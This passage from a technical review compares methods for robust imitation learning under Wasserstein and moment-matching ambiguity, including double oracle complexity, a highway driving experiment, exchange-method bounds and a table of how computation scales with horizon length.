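This result doesn't settle the case of a few demonstrations. The proof needs weights as fine as 1/2ᴷ, whereas N demonstrations have weights in multiples of 1/N. It also uses powers of the Euclidean distance, which are sums over the steps only when the power is two. Taşkesen and colleagues give a polynomial-time dynamic program for two points when all values lie on a fixed, bounded grid. It appears to be unknown whether an algorithm can run in time polynomial in both N and T when the demonstrations are equally weighted and the metric is a sum over the steps.

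Dynamic programming becomes straightforward again if each step has its own Wasserstein ball. Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, put a ball around the next-state distribution for every state, action and time step. The adversary's choice in one ball doesn't restrict its choices in the others, so the worst case splits into |S||A|T small problems for |S| states and |A| actions. Duality reduces each problem to a search over one dual variable. Yang (2018), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control*, uses a ball around recorded disturbances and lets the adversary choose again at every stage. In that setting, a guarantee for one stage extends to any number of stages without lowering the confidence level.

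Both papers guard against errors in the environment, not in the demonstrator's behaviour. They also limit the adversary separately at each step, so it can't concentrate its changes in one step. For example, a ball of radius 0.125 at each of four steps rules out a change of 0.5 at a single step, which one ball of radius 0.5 over the whole trajectory would allow.

### Matching features instead of limiting distance

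A moment set avoids the need for a transport plan. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang, 2021), the adversary can choose any demonstrator policy whose expected feature total matches the recordings. The learner picks a policy to minimise the loss between its behaviour and the adversary's, such as the distance between two robots' positions at each step, and the adversary tries to maximise that loss. If the loss is logarithmic and both players choose distributions over trajectories, the solution is maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Other losses give policies that maximise a generalised form of entropy.

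An earlier method by Chen and colleagues represented each player's policy as a mixture of deterministic policies. Because these policies may change over time, there can be up to |A|^(|S|T) of them, or 531,441 with three states, three actions and four steps.

Bashiri and colleagues instead use the probability of each state-action pair at each step, which takes |S||A|T numbers, or 36 in this example. These are enough because the loss and the features both add up over time. Let p_t and q_t list the probabilities for the learner and the demonstrator at step t, and let the matrix L contain the loss for every two pairs. The problem becomes

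minimise over w: the maximum over q of the minimum over p of Σ_t p_t·Lq_t + w·(Φ_q − Φ̄),

where Φ_q is the demonstrator's expected feature total and Φ̄ the recorded mean. Both p and q must satisfy the flow constraints, and the weights w enforce the match. They also serve as the inferred reward.

To solve the problem, they add a penalty on the squared length of w. This gives a formula for the best w and leaves a concave problem in q, with a penalty for mismatched features. Each round finds the learner's best response by linear programming, takes a gradient step in q, and projects the result back onto the flow constraints. Having fewer variables does not by itself limit the number of rounds. The matrix L also has (|S||A|)² entries unless the loss has a simpler structure.

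A version for stationary policies replaces the probabilities at each step with discounted occupancy measures and needs only |S||A| numbers. But multiplying two occupancy measures compares where the learner is at any time with where the demonstrator is at any other, so a learner that follows a deterministic demonstrator exactly can still have a positive loss.

The per-step probabilities also help with the open Wasserstein problem. Under the sum metric, any transport plan between trajectories also gives a plan for each step, so if a policy's distribution is within ε of the data, its per-step Wasserstein distances from the data add up to at most ε. Combining this condition with the flow constraints gives a linear program with about (N + 1)|S||A|T variables. The program never underestimates the worst-case loss, but it may overestimate it because the adversary can pair steps in ways that no single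 pairing of trajectories does.

### Does the double oracle method really slow down exponentially?

Chen and colleagues avoided listing all the policies by using the double oracle method, which starts with a few policies for each player, solves that small game, adds each player's best response to the other's mixture, and repeats until neither player can improve. Bashiri and colleagues compared the two approaches on a grid where an agent walks to a target and random moves sometimes divert it. They ran both until convergence and averaged the times over eight repetitions.

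| Size | Per-step probabilities (seconds) | Double oracle (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.6 | 30.1 | 19 |
| 432 | 1.8 | 42.1 | 23 |
| 1,024 | 6.0 | 141.1 | 24 |
| 2,000 | 98.6 | 608.1 | 6 |
| 3,500 | 496 | 2,020 | 4 |
| 5,500 | 881 | 4,970 | 6 |

The two methods reached nearly equal final costs, so the new method saved time without losing quality. But from size 1,024 to 5,500, the new method's running time grew 147-fold, while the double oracle method's grew 35-fold. These running times don't show the exponential growth possible in the worst case.

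The table also does not isolate the effect of the horizon. The paper does not define "size", but the values closely fit 2n³, which is what an n × n grid with 2n steps would give. If so, the grid and the horizon grew together, and the largest test had a 14 × 14 grid and 28 steps.

The worst case does occur in other games. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, construct a game in which two players each choose a number, one binary digit at a time. The player with the larger number wins, and wins twice as much if it is larger by exactly one. The best response is therefore never more than one above the largest number tried so far, so that largest number rises by at most one per round. From a random start, a game with k digits takes on the order of 2ᵏ rounds, or about a million for 20 digits.

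The payoffs depend only on the per-step probabilities, and a mixture of at most |S||A|T + 1 deterministic policies can produce any valid set of these. The difficulty is therefore finding the right policies, rather than having to mix very many of them, which Bashiri and colleagues worry a solution might require. In the number game, each player needs only a single policy, but the method still takes exponentially long to find it. Zhang and Sandholm add that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds often suffice, even in very large games. Their lower bound does not cover imitation games with additive losses.

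### The highway test

The other main experiment tested accuracy on a simulated three-lane highway, where a car could change lanes and drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. The features were the car's speed, its lane and the distances to the nearest cars ahead and behind in each lane. The demonstrations came from a policy that chose actions partly at random, so they contained mistakes. Bashiri and colleagues compared their method with Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, maximum margin planning and a related method called LEARCH. For each method, they computed the best deterministic policy for the inferred reward and tested it on the original highway and four new ones.

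The robust method did very well at matching the optimal actions and earning reward. Maximum margin planning and apprenticeship learning got worse as the number of demonstrations rose, which Bashiri and colleagues attribute to the mistakes becoming more apparent. They did not test maximum entropy learning, although a maximum entropy policy had produced the demonstrations. The test therefore doesn't show whether the new loss improves on the logarithmic one. In a separate test on the grid, Euclidean distance led to fewer wrong actions than three less specific losses.

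### Bounds for the exchange method and the conic program

For the exchange method, the theoretical bound is much further from the number of rounds seen in practice. Snow and Krishnamurthy state that the number of rounds grows at most like (1/δ + 1)^(2TM+2), for M radars, T time steps and tolerance δ. With M = 3, T = 5 and δ = 0.1, this is 11³², or about 2 × 10³³, whereas their simulations took about 10 rounds. With these values of M and δ, each extra time step multiplies the bound by about 1.8 million. They tested only T = 5, so how the actual number of rounds grows with T is unknown.

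The bound comes from a packing argument, as does the proof that the exchange method stops. For the bound, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* applies the argument to the solutions of successive rounds instead of the added data points. Any two solutions must be more than δ/G apart, where G limits how fast the constraints change with the unknowns, because the later solution satisfies a constraint that the earlier one violates by more than δ. If the n unknowns lie within R₀ of the origin, at most (GR₀/δ + 1)ⁿ solutions fit. The simpler expression for the radars leaves out GR₀, whose effect also grows exponentially with n, so the full bound can be even larger.

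In the radar problem, T is in the exponent because each time step adds two unknowns per radar. A linear reward has k weights regardless of T, so n is k + N + 1, and T affects only G and R₀. The guarantee is then polynomial in T but still exponential in the number of demonstrations. In each round, the search for violated constraints can use the dynamic program above.

The conic program over occupancy measures has no such rounds, and its size grows only linearly with T. It needs about 2N|S|T(|A| + 1) multipliers, or 3.3 million for 50 demonstrations of 28 steps on a 14 × 14 grid with five actions. On the same problem, the dynamic program evaluates 1.4 million charges per price and needs no general-purpose solver. When outcomes are certain and both programs use the same metric, they find the same worst case for a given reward. The conic program also finds the reward, but it may have to be solved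 2k times to cover every way of normalising the weights.

In the table below, F is again the number of feasible transitions.

| Method | What grows with T | How |
|---|---|---|
| Norm penalty, unrestricted support | Additions for the feature totals | Linearly |
| Z(w) in maximum entropy learning | Passes over the transitions | Linearly |
| Adversary's search, sum metric | N·T·F operations per price | Linearly |
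| Adversary's search, maximum metric | The same, for each of M limits | Linearly if M is fixed |
| Adversary's search, time warping | Pairs of new and recorded steps | Quadratically |
| Adversary's search, k feature totals | Running totals to remember | Like Tᵏ⁺¹ for 0-or-1 features |
| Exchange method, radar problem | Number of unknowns | Exponential bound on rounds; about 10 seen at T = 5 |
| Exchange method, linear reward | Work per round and bound on rounds | Polynomially; the bound is exponential in N |
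| Conic program over occupancy measures | Variables and constraints | Linearly in size; solving time can grow faster |
| Feature matching, per-step probabilities | Variables | Linearly |
| Feature matching, double oracle | Deterministic policies | Exponentially in number; far fewer usually needed |
| Separate ball for each state, action and step | One-step problems | Linearly |
| One ball, distribution produced by a policy, random outcomes | Ways to divide trajectories among demonstrations | Unknown for several demonstrations; polynomial-time bounds exist |
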